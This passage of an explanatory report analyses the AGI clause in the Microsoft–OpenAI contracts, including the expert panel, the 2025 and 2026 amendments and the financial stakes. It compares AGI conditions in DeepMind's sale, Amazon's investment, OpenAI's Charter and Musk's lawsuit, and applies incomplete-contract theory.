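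A panel applying the 2019 definition would easily reject the declaration for the coding agent, because programming is a small share of paid work. OpenAI could object that the panel had ignored all the other work the agent's programs could do. A court reviewing an expert determination might consider that objection, since it depends on the meaning of "system", but would probably agree with the panel. A court reviewing an arbitration award would barely consider the objection.

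If the panel confirmed the declaration, Microsoft rather than OpenAI would have reason to challenge the decision. Microsoft could complain that a member had a financial interest in OpenAI, or that the panel had applied the profit test when the contract called for the 2019 definition. Either complaint could succeed under both kinds of procedure. A complaint that the experts had overrated the agent would probably fail under both, and Microsoft would have to accept the decision, as it had agreed to do, even if it was wrong.

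The panel also made the threat of declaring AGI on thin evidence less useful to OpenAI. When the board decided alone, such a declaration would have left Microsoft unsure of its licence for months while a court considered the case. From October 2025, the main rights would change only after the outside panel had agreed, and a rejection would have embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI had announced no declaration by April 2026, when the companies dropped AGI as a trigger.

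## What a declaration of AGI would have changed, and why the clause was dropped

If the expert panel had confirmed a declaration of AGI, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models but would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. Under the 2019 terms, it would have lost the technology altogether. Since April 2026, AGI has had no known effect on the contract.

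### The rights under each agreement

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a right that AGI would have changed, and "†?" marks one where the evidence is unclear. The 2019 column comes mostly from OpenAI's public statements, and the 2023 column from press reports. The last two columns come from the companies' announcements, except for the 20 percent figure, which comes from the press.

| Right | 2019 | 2023, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
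|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to models | "Pre-AGI" technology only † | Through 2030, but sources disagree about AGI †? | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI † | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research IP | No separate rule known | No separate rule known | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first † | Not mentioned |
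| Cloud exclusivity | Azure is the exclusive provider | Azure is the exclusive provider; "sufficient AGI" could reportedly end Microsoft's exclusive rights † | API products only on Azure until AGI † | Azure normally gets products first, but any cloud can sell them |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | None known | 20% of revenue; effect of AGI unclear †? | 20% of revenue until verified AGI † | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
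| Microsoft's freedom to build AGI | No limit known | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Free to build it; limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's IP before a declaration † | Not mentioned |

API products are products that other companies build into their own software through an application programming interface. A bank that wanted an OpenAI model inside its own app had to get it from OpenAI or Azure, even if its other systems ran on Amazon's cloud. ChatGPT is not an API product, so from October 2025 OpenAI could run it anywhere.

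"Research IP" in the October agreement means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. OpenAI did not count model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research IP, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to them after AGI. But OpenAI did count models "intended for internal deployment or research only," so Microsoft's right to post-AGI models covered an AGI that OpenAI sold but probably not one that OpenAI kept for its own researchers. This gap could have mattered a great deal, because a laboratory with an AGI might well use it first to build the next one.

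The end of Microsoft's research rights would have been hard to enforce. Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft could place 20 of its staff inside OpenAI, and Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site in California, reports that the number will rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. OpenAI could have stopped sending documents to Microsoft as soon as AGI was verified, but Microsoft's engineers would still have remembered what they had learned.

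### Did Microsoft have rights to AGI before October 2025?

Accounts of the 2023 agreement conflict on its most important term. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described Microsoft's access under the 2023 deal as including AGI.

Other accounts contradict this. The Information itself reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had access through 2030, and that the "only risk" was a decision by OpenAI's board that its AI could outsmart humans. Piedmont Exedra, covering the same day of the trial as Luciano-Adams, reported that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in post-AGI technology and that it gained one only in the 2025 restructuring. Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* also dates the change to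 October 2025.

OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 said that Microsoft's rights to models and products "now" include post-AGI models. The word "now" is the best evidence that Microsoft lacked this right before, because the companies would hardly have presented it as new if Microsoft had held it since 2023. Microsoft also spent much of 2025 trying to get rid of the clause, which it would have had less reason to do if its access was safe until 2030.

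Molo's description still deserves some weight because he had seen documents that reporters hadn't, though he was trying to show that Microsoft had gained more and more control over OpenAI. Both versions could be partly right if the 2023 contract let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's technology after AGI but ended its exclusive right to sell it. The signed agreement would settle the matter, but it isn't public.

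### What a year's delay was worth

If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would receive $10 billion a year, or about $830 million a month. Microsoft could spend $100 million on lawyers and expert witnesses to delay the panel by a month and still gain about $730 million.

Microsoft's net gain is less than $10 billion because it also owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. Paying $10 billion makes OpenAI worth roughly $10 billion less, which reduces the value of Microsoft's stake by $2.7 billion. Ignoring tax, each year of delay therefore leaves Microsoft $7.3 billion better off and OpenAI's other shareholders $7.3 billion worse off. Those shareholders include the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose 26 percent stake loses $2.6 billion in value.

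If revenue grew by 50 percent a year, payments of $10 billion in the first year would rise to $15 billion in the second and $22.5 billion in the third, so the two companies would have more money at stake each year that a declaration of AGI was delayed. But OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would make the payments over a longer period, so Microsoft might have waited years for some of the money.

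The other rights added to the conflict.

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Who gains from an early finding of AGI | Who gains from a late one |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | OpenAI, which stops paying | Microsoft |
| Exclusive licence and API sales on Azure | OpenAI, and rival clouds such as Amazon's | Microsoft |
| Research IP | OpenAI, which can keep its methods secret | Microsoft, though only through 2030 |
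| Limits on computing power | Microsoft, which can train larger models with OpenAI's IP | OpenAI |

Only the last row gave Microsoft a reason to want AGI declared early, and it was probably a weak one. OpenAI described the limits as far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, and they didn't apply to models Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology.

On these numbers, OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI even if it expected the expert panel to reject the claim. If it thought that declaring right away had a one-in-five chance of bringing verification forward by a year, the attempt would be worth $2 billion on average, far more than the panel could plausibly cost. Yet OpenAI announced no declaration in the six months that the October terms lasted, so the money alone is a poor guide to what it did. It may have thought the chance was close to zero, or that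 a public rejection would damage it with customers and investors. The contract may also have limited how often it could try.

### The 2025 negotiation

By December 2024, the two companies were already considering removing the clause, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft wanted it out. Nadella had worried about depending on OpenAI since at least April 2022. In an email that month, which GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's operating system in its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI by outsourcing so much of its core technology, and had given up scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft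 could have lost the technology and been left with AI teams it had deliberately given too little computing power.

OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to its restructuring. Microsoft could threaten to withhold it, and OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent.

Microsoft's threat was much stronger than OpenAI's, because Microsoft only had to refuse to sign a document, whereas OpenAI would have had to defend a weak declaration of AGI in court. OpenAI was also in more of a hurry. Fortune (2025) reports that the talks with Microsoft lasted nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring, while Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models and could keep selling them during the talks.

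Microsoft could demand only so much, though, because it would also be hurt if OpenAI failed to raise money. It agreed to a stake worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. Nadella testified that Microsoft might have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company instead of a public benefit corporation, which must also consider a stated public purpose.

The October agreement kept the clause but removed its most serious consequence by giving Microsoft access to post-AGI models through 2032. Microsoft also got OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. OpenAI got its restructuring and no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing. It could also serve American national security customers on any cloud, release some models with open weights, and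 keep its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence. AGI would still free OpenAI from exclusivity and the revenue share.

Fortune wrote that Microsoft seemed to have won significant concessions, and this is true of the AGI terms. Microsoft had removed the risk it feared most, which was losing OpenAI's models when they became most valuable. The main things it could still lose were money and exclusivity.

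It is harder to say how much the threats contributed to this result. The report about the coding agent came from unnamed people during the negotiation. At that point, OpenAI could have benefited from seeming willing to declare AGI, and Microsoft could have benefited from making OpenAI look reckless. The final terms are public, but they would look much the same if neither side had made a threat.

### The April 2026 amendment

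Two months after the companies jointly stated that the AGI terms were unchanged, they signed an amendment that left AGI with no obvious role in their agreement.

A deal between OpenAI and Amazon seems to have been the immediate reason the clause was dropped. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity that used Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but didn't sue. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to put any product except API products on any cloud, so a lawsuit would probably have been about whether Frontier was an API product.

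OpenAI could have ended Azure exclusivity by persuading a panel that it had built AGI, but it chose to make a deal with Microsoft instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. The companies didn't disclose the limit, but The Information later reported that it was $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI would reach that limit after earning $190 billion.

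In the invented example, OpenAI pays $10 billion a year and reaches the $38 billion limit after 3.8 years. The table compares the total it would have paid under each agreement, assuming the limit counts only payments made after the amendment.

| When the panel would have verified AGI | Total under the October 2025 terms | Total under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | $20 billion | $38 billion |
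| After 3.8 years | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| After 8 years | $80 billion | $38 billion |

OpenAI therefore gave up a chance to stop paying early in return for protection against paying for a very long time. It could have made this trade even if it expected to build AGI soon, because it also gained the right to sell through every cloud, which may be worth more than the payments. It might also have doubted that a panel would agree that it had built AGI.

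Both companies had other reasons to want fixed dates. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many observers thought the new deal would help with that, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins*. Under the old terms, a buyer of OpenAI shares would have had to guess when a panel with no published criteria would reach a decision, and in the example a six-year difference changes the bill by $60 billion.

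Microsoft was relying less on OpenAI's models but still depended heavily on OpenAI's money. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, pointed out that Microsoft was also working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic and could now offer customers whichever models were best. His colleague Wes Miller thought the change might distract regulators who suspected Microsoft of locking customers in. Microsoft had also started using its freedom to compete, and in June it released seven models of its own for tasks such as coding and speech (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

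Microsoft made $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, estimates that this was about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Analysts were still asking how much of the $24.1 billion was shared revenue and how much was payment for services. Only the shared revenue had ever depended on AGI, since no published term let OpenAI stop buying Azure services once it reached AGI.

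The April announcement doesn't quite prove that the whole clause is gone. It settles the payments and ends exclusivity, which makes "exclusive until AGI" meaningless. But neither company mentioned research IP, the limits on computing power or the expert panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell". Field went further and wrote that there was no longer a panel. She is probably right, and Brockman later said much the same about the contract. But Microsoft's research rights could in principle still end with a finding of AGI.

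*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) is almost certainly a late account of the April amendment, although it is dated July 28 and says the companies had changed their partnership "again". All the terms it reports match those of April 27, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030. Neither company is known to have announced a change in July, and Yicai's article, published ten days after Malik's, treats April as the latest update.

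### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the amendment. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

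When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from the technology site The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also sees a commercial purpose in the phrase "AGI era", because OpenAI was planning to list its shares.

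OpenAI may have felt free to claim AGI once the claim had no legal consequences. Lawyers usually advise executives not to use a contractual term loosely, and Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. If OpenAI had still needed to convince a panel that a system met a written definition, Microsoft would have used that remark against it.

But this interpretation fits the financial incentives poorly. Before the April 2026 amendment to the contract, a finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI billions of dollars, but afterwards it would have saved nothing. If the contract had been the main influence on what OpenAI's executives said, they should have made their boldest claims before the amendment. The planned share sale better explains the timing, since investors might pay more for a company they believed had built AGI.

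The simplest explanation for Brockman's remarks is that Astra was a much better model than its predecessors. According to Forlini, OpenAI's previous best model scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, far below Astra. But the contract and the technology both changed between April and September, so nobody can tell from one press briefing which change affected what Brockman was willing to say. His remarks are also not evidence about whether Astra is AGI, because he named no definition and OpenAI would owe no money if he was wrong.

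### Was the clause worth keeping?

The technology journalist Steven Levy has argued that deleting the clause loses a useful test, and Astra illustrates his point. If OpenAI had released Astra under the October 2025 terms, it could have asked a panel of outside experts to assess Brockman's belief and saved a great deal of money if they agreed. Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in Astra, and would have known far more about OpenAI's models than most critics do. Without the clause, as Field points out, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

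Companies can describe their products however they like at a launch. A formal declaration of AGI would have been a valuable test because OpenAI would have had to choose a system and a date, and risk a public rejection.

The public might not have learned much from the panel's decision, because its criteria were secret and the companies had not promised to publish its reasons. A finding of "AGI" might have meant only that OpenAI had a very lucrative product, and a rejection might have meant only that OpenAI hadn't met the standard of proof.

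Another argument for dropping the clause is that, even before any declaration of AGI, it gave OpenAI a financial reason to exaggerate its progress and Microsoft a reason to play that progress down, although both were among the best-informed sources on the subject. The clause may also have discouraged OpenAI from publishing its own scale of AI capabilities. Dropping it helped customers too, because businesses that wanted OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud no longer had to wait for a ruling on AGI.

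Levy's argument is weakened because the clause no longer served its original purpose of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence. The companies had abandoned that purpose six months earlier. From October 2025, Microsoft could sell OpenAI's post-AGI models through 2032, subject only to "appropriate safety guardrails" that neither company defined. After that change, a finding of AGI would mostly have moved money from Microsoft to OpenAI and let other cloud companies sell the same models. The public lost a possible outside verdict on AGI when the clause was deleted, but the safeguard that OpenAI had advertised since 2019 was already gone.

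## AGI conditions in other agreements and in court

Google reportedly agreed to a condition about AGI when it was buying the London laboratory DeepMind, about five years before Microsoft accepted one. OpenAI's Charter contains a promise that depends on a rival's progress towards AGI, and Amazon may have agreed in 2026 to pay OpenAI $35 billion if OpenAI achieved AGI. Elon Musk asked a court to rule that OpenAI had already built AGI.

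### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, after Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating how independent DeepMind would be. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* first reported the contract behind those terms in 2019, an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that the two companies signed before the sale. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so Google could not take over the technology on its own.

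One unnamed person familiar with the sale described the contract to Hodson. A second, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The contract's wording, its definition of AGI, the names of the other board members and the voting rules are still secret.

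Without the wording, outsiders can't tell when the board's power would begin. If "core AGI technology" meant the methods that DeepMind hoped would lead to AGI, the board controlled much of the laboratory's research from the start. If it meant only a finished AGI, the board had nothing to control until somebody decided that DeepMind had built one. If the board made that decision, the founders had the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's directors, because deciding that DeepMind had built AGI would have given them control of it.

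It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and the owner of an English company can normally replace its directors. The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, so if only Google and DeepMind had signed, Google could have appointed DeepMind directors who would consent. Hodson's source considered the board's legal position solid. For that to be true, someone Google couldn't replace, such as the founders personally, must have had the right to go to court.

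Even a secure legal right would have been hard to use, because DeepMind depended on Google's money. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services. A board that refused to hand over an AGI would have needed somebody else to pay for the computers it ran on. The staff probably gave the founders better protection, because many felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could easily have found jobs at Facebook or Apple.

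DeepMind's health division partly tests how well an internal panel could protect it. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel for the division and wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would become part of Google's own health business, and it gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned, reportedly because Suleyman scoffed at giving the panel the powers of company directors. DeepMind said no hospital contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. The comparison is unfair to the Ethics Board in one respect, because the health panel never had control over who owned the technology.

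DeepMind's founders kept asking Google for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks on the subject. The founders had sought, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The talks are a reason to doubt the stronger accounts of the earlier agreement, because the founders would have had much less to negotiate for if they had already secured control of any AGI. But they may also have wanted control over systems that fell short of AGI, which the agreement might not have covered.

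In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Neither company is known to have said whether the Ethics Board kept any rights. If it did, its members would have trouble telling what they controlled, because the merged lab's Gemini models combine both groups' work and run on Google's chips.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed on February 27, 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion by the end of March, and OpenAI announced that the other $35 billion would follow once certain conditions were met. Earlier that month, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching AGI.

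The signed documents confirm the part about the listing. Amazon disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator, that it could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones". The contract, which Amazon filed as *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the second trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition. The visible text does not mention AGI.

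Amazon left the procedure visible. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of a Mandatory Funding Event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares. If Amazon disputed that the event had happened, the two companies would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and both gave up the right to a jury. The visible text does not provide for an expert panel.

Five business days is too short to find out whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, so the milestone was probably something Amazon could confirm quickly, such as a revenue figure. It could still have been AGI if the companies relied on somebody else's decision. In February 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still provided for a panel to verify AGI, and Amazon could have quickly checked whether the panel had done so. This is a guess, but it shows how a contract can depend on AGI without defining it.

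GeekWire quoted Altman as saying in a television interview on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no such clause. But his remark is consistent with the reported condition, which would have made Amazon pay rather than stopped the deal.

Under an AGI condition of this kind, Amazon would have received shares at a price fixed in advance, whereas Microsoft stood to lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI. The $35 billion was for 50,895,254 shares, or about $688 each. The value of a forced purchase to Amazon depends on what the shares are worth when OpenAI sends its notice.

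| Value of a share when OpenAI gives notice | Amazon's gain or loss on the $35 billion | Would Amazon have bought anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | Gains about $10.8 billion | Yes |
| $688 | None | Perhaps |
| $500 | Loses about $9.6 billion | No |

If investors believed that OpenAI had built AGI, its shares would probably be worth more than $688 and Amazon would buy them willingly. Amazon would have reason to object only if the shares had fallen. That could happen if competitors had equally good systems and profits were low, but it would more often mean that investors didn't believe OpenAI's claim. A dispute would therefore be most likely when the evidence for AGI was weak.

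The condition made no known difference. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. It disclosed the last payment on July 31 without giving a reason. OpenAI had not gone public. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, summarises a Financial Times report that neither trigger had been met. The article describes the second trigger as a major technological breakthrough in AI. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud business to supply OpenAI with computing services.

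The size of the payments supports this account. Either trigger would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, and in the second quarter it bought well under half of them. The contract allowed a partial purchase if regulators had approved only some of the shares, but a voluntary purchase is the simpler explanation.

Amazon's obligation ended when it paid. If it had waited to pay, Brockman's remark in September that OpenAI had reached AGI could have been expensive. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its president's personal belief counted as a Mandatory Funding Event, and Amazon would have wanted to know whether to expect a notice.

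### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The Charter covers the opposite case, in which another laboratory is ahead. OpenAI promised to stop competing with such a project and start helping it, because it worried that laboratories racing to finish would have no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

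This condition depends on a forecast, so a project can meet it without ever building AGI. Small differences of opinion can also change whether it is met. If a project has a 25 percent chance of success each year, its chance over two years is 44 percent, and OpenAI can keep competing. At 30 percent a year, the two-year chance is 51 percent, and OpenAI has to stop. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those yearly figures over the other. The outcome after two years would not settle which was right either, because a project with a 51 percent chance still fails almost half the time.

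OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the condition had been met, so in practice the decision falls to its own board. The directors would need to know about a competitor's unreleased models, computing plans and recent failures, all of which laboratories guard closely. A rival that wanted OpenAI out of the market would have reason to exaggerate its progress, and OpenAI's directors could be equally biased toward understating it. Even if they accepted that a rival was close to AGI, they could decide that it wasn't safety-conscious enough, or that OpenAI was closer.

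Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and the rival has made the same promise. If each believes the other is ahead, both should stop racing and offer to help the other. But each is much more likely to believe that it is ahead, so both keep racing and neither thinks it has broken its promise. The promise works best when one laboratory is indisputably ahead, but in that case the race that worried OpenAI is mostly over.

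As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported that its board approached Anthropic about a merger just after firing Altman. The board also needed a new chief executive that week, so the approach is poor evidence that it thought Anthropic was close to AGI.

Keeping the promise would cost OpenAI far more now than in 2018, when it had no Microsoft contract and little to sell. It has since committed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and expanded its agreement with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI stopped competing, its revenue would fall, but it would presumably still owe that money. Some of the computing capacity might be useful to the project it was helping, and is perhaps the most valuable help it could give.

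The Charter's case-by-case agreements could also cause OpenAI legal trouble. OpenAI is free to leave a market by itself, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree not to compete, and regulators could see the agreements that way. The two laboratories would have to persuade them that they were combining their research for safety and not dividing up customers.

No outsider has an obvious right to enforce OpenAI's promise to stop competing. A rival that has signed nothing with OpenAI and given nothing in return normally can't sue over a public statement. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit could treat the Charter as evidence of its mission, but they would probably hesitate to order a company to stop competing because of a forecast.

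### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, seeking as an early donor to hold it to its founding promises. His complaint contained probably the most direct claim about AGI that anyone has put to a judge. He alleged that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and he asked the court to declare this.

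The complaint described AGI broadly, as a machine with humanlike intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. As evidence, Musk's lawyers cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. They also cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, which suggested that GPT-4 could be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI. Microsoft was a party to the licence, and within a year its researchers' paper had become evidence in a lawsuit about that licence. This may help explain why OpenAI was later cautious about publishing its own scale.

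Musk also objected to who would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board was supposed to make that decision, but Musk alleged in his complaint that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence to do so. He was in effect asking a judge to decide instead. He too had an interest in the answer, because he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

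OpenAI denied the claim. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs, but that people still did overwhelmingly more of the economy's work. That reply fits the definition in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which was not yet public, much better than the complaint did, and Musk would almost certainly have lost under the contract's wording. Passing the bar exam is not paid legal work, and a model can do it without being able to handle a client's case. Even the best model in OpenAI's GDPval test scored just under 50 percent in October 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release.

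The court might never have considered the licence's wording, because Musk had not signed the licence and courts rarely let an outsider enforce or reinterpret a contract between two companies that are both content with it. His lawyers tried to get round this by relying on a "Founding Agreement" between Musk, Altman and Brockman, but OpenAI denied that it existed. Musk withdrew the complaint in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on any of his claims, and sued again in federal court that August.

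By the time the federal case reached a jury in 2026, it was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for its intended purpose. AGI came up constantly because OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the lawyers from going into detail about AGI's dangers, partly to spare the jurors. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to The Information.

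Her limit was sensible because whether OpenAI had misused Musk's donations didn't depend on whether it had built AGI or come near it. Testimony on whether AGI might be catastrophic would have taken days and could have frightened jurors into punishing OpenAI for something other than a breach. But the limit also meant that the trial produced no finding about what "AGI" means, even though it made more of OpenAI's documents about AGI public than any other event.

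*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before finding that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. They therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises or built AGI. Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, in which Musk had sought $150 billion. An appeal would also have to address the deadline first.

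As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have ruled on whether any AI system is AGI. American courts rule only on actual disputes between parties with something at stake, and the companies with the most at stake never brought such a dispute to court. OpenAI made no formal declaration for Microsoft to contest, and the two companies settled their differences by rewriting their contract. Amazon paid before anyone had to decide whether its condition had been met. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in private and, as far as anyone knows, never sued. Musk did sue, but he had no rights under the contract he wanted the court to apply.

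### Conditions about money and conditions about control

| Case | Definition of AGI | Decider | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Google, before the 2014 sale | Secret | Probably the Ethics Board, which included the founders | Unknown | The board controls the technology |
| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | Redacted, if the contract has one | OpenAI gives notice; a Delaware court settles disputes | Redacted | Amazon buys the remaining shares |
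| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Nobody named; in practice OpenAI's board | A forecast about a rival | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| Musk's first complaint, 2024 | Humanlike intelligence across many tasks | A court | Exam scores and a research paper | GPT-4 falls outside Microsoft's licence |

Only Amazon's condition was purely about money, and its terms are the easiest to identify. It had a price, a notice period, a court and an expiry date at the end of 2028. The Charter promise has none of these, and any in DeepMind's agreement are secret. Part of the reason is that Amazon's lawyers were writing about a payment that might fall due within months, while the Charter and DeepMind's agreement dealt with something that might be decades away. Amazon also had to describe the deal to its own shareholders.

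A court can also correct a mistake about money. If Amazon had paid $35 billion on a false notice, a judge could have ordered OpenAI to return it with interest. But if Google had taken an AGI that belonged under the Ethics Board's control and built it into its products, a ruling two years later could not have undone what the system had already done or erased what Google's engineers had learned about how it worked. A condition about control therefore needs a faster and more trusted decision-maker than a condition about money. In the two examples here, the decision was either left to the founders themselves or not assigned to anyone in particular.

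Musk's claim involved both control and money. He wanted GPT-4 out of Microsoft's control, which would also have taken a very profitable product away from a competitor.

Control conditions can have some influence even if no court enforces them. During years of bargaining, DeepMind's founders could remind Google of what it had signed, and employees who joined OpenAI because of its Charter can resign or protest if it ignores the Charter's promise. But while Microsoft and Amazon could each settle an awkward condition by agreeing on a price with OpenAI, the Charter's promise was made for the benefit of humanity, which has nobody to negotiate for it.

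## What outsiders could check, and which conditions are easier to check

A company that wants to enforce an AGI condition has to convince a judge, an arbitrator or a panel that somebody has built AGI. Economists call a fact observable if both parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. For example, a restaurant and its fishmonger can both tell when fish is slightly past its best, but its freshness isn't verifiable because the fish will be gone by the time a judge hears the case. The price is verifiable because the invoice will still exist.

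### Why companies renegotiate what they can't prove

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract covers every situation, and when one isn't covered, the outcome depends on who controls the assets. If a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft didn't settle who could run a new model, it would matter a great deal that the model was on Microsoft's servers.

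Hart and John Moore applied this to renegotiation in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before either knows what the product will be worth or what it will cost to make. Both find out later, but a court can't, so the contract can depend only on things a court can check, such as whether the seller delivered. Once the two sides know the value and the cost, the old terms often suit neither of them, and they write new ones. Each side expects this and invests less at the start, because the other will take part of the gain when they renegotiate.

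An AGI clause has the same weakness. Suppose a finding of AGI would save OpenAI $10 billion that it otherwise owes Microsoft. Even if both companies know whether OpenAI has built AGI, an out-of-court settlement would let OpenAI keep roughly $10 billion multiplied by its chance of winning in court.

| How well a court can recognise AGI | Chance that OpenAI wins if it has AGI | Chance if it doesn't | Settlement if it has AGI | Settlement if it doesn't |
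|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100% | 0% | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Moderately well | 50% | 30% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | $4 billion | $4 billion |

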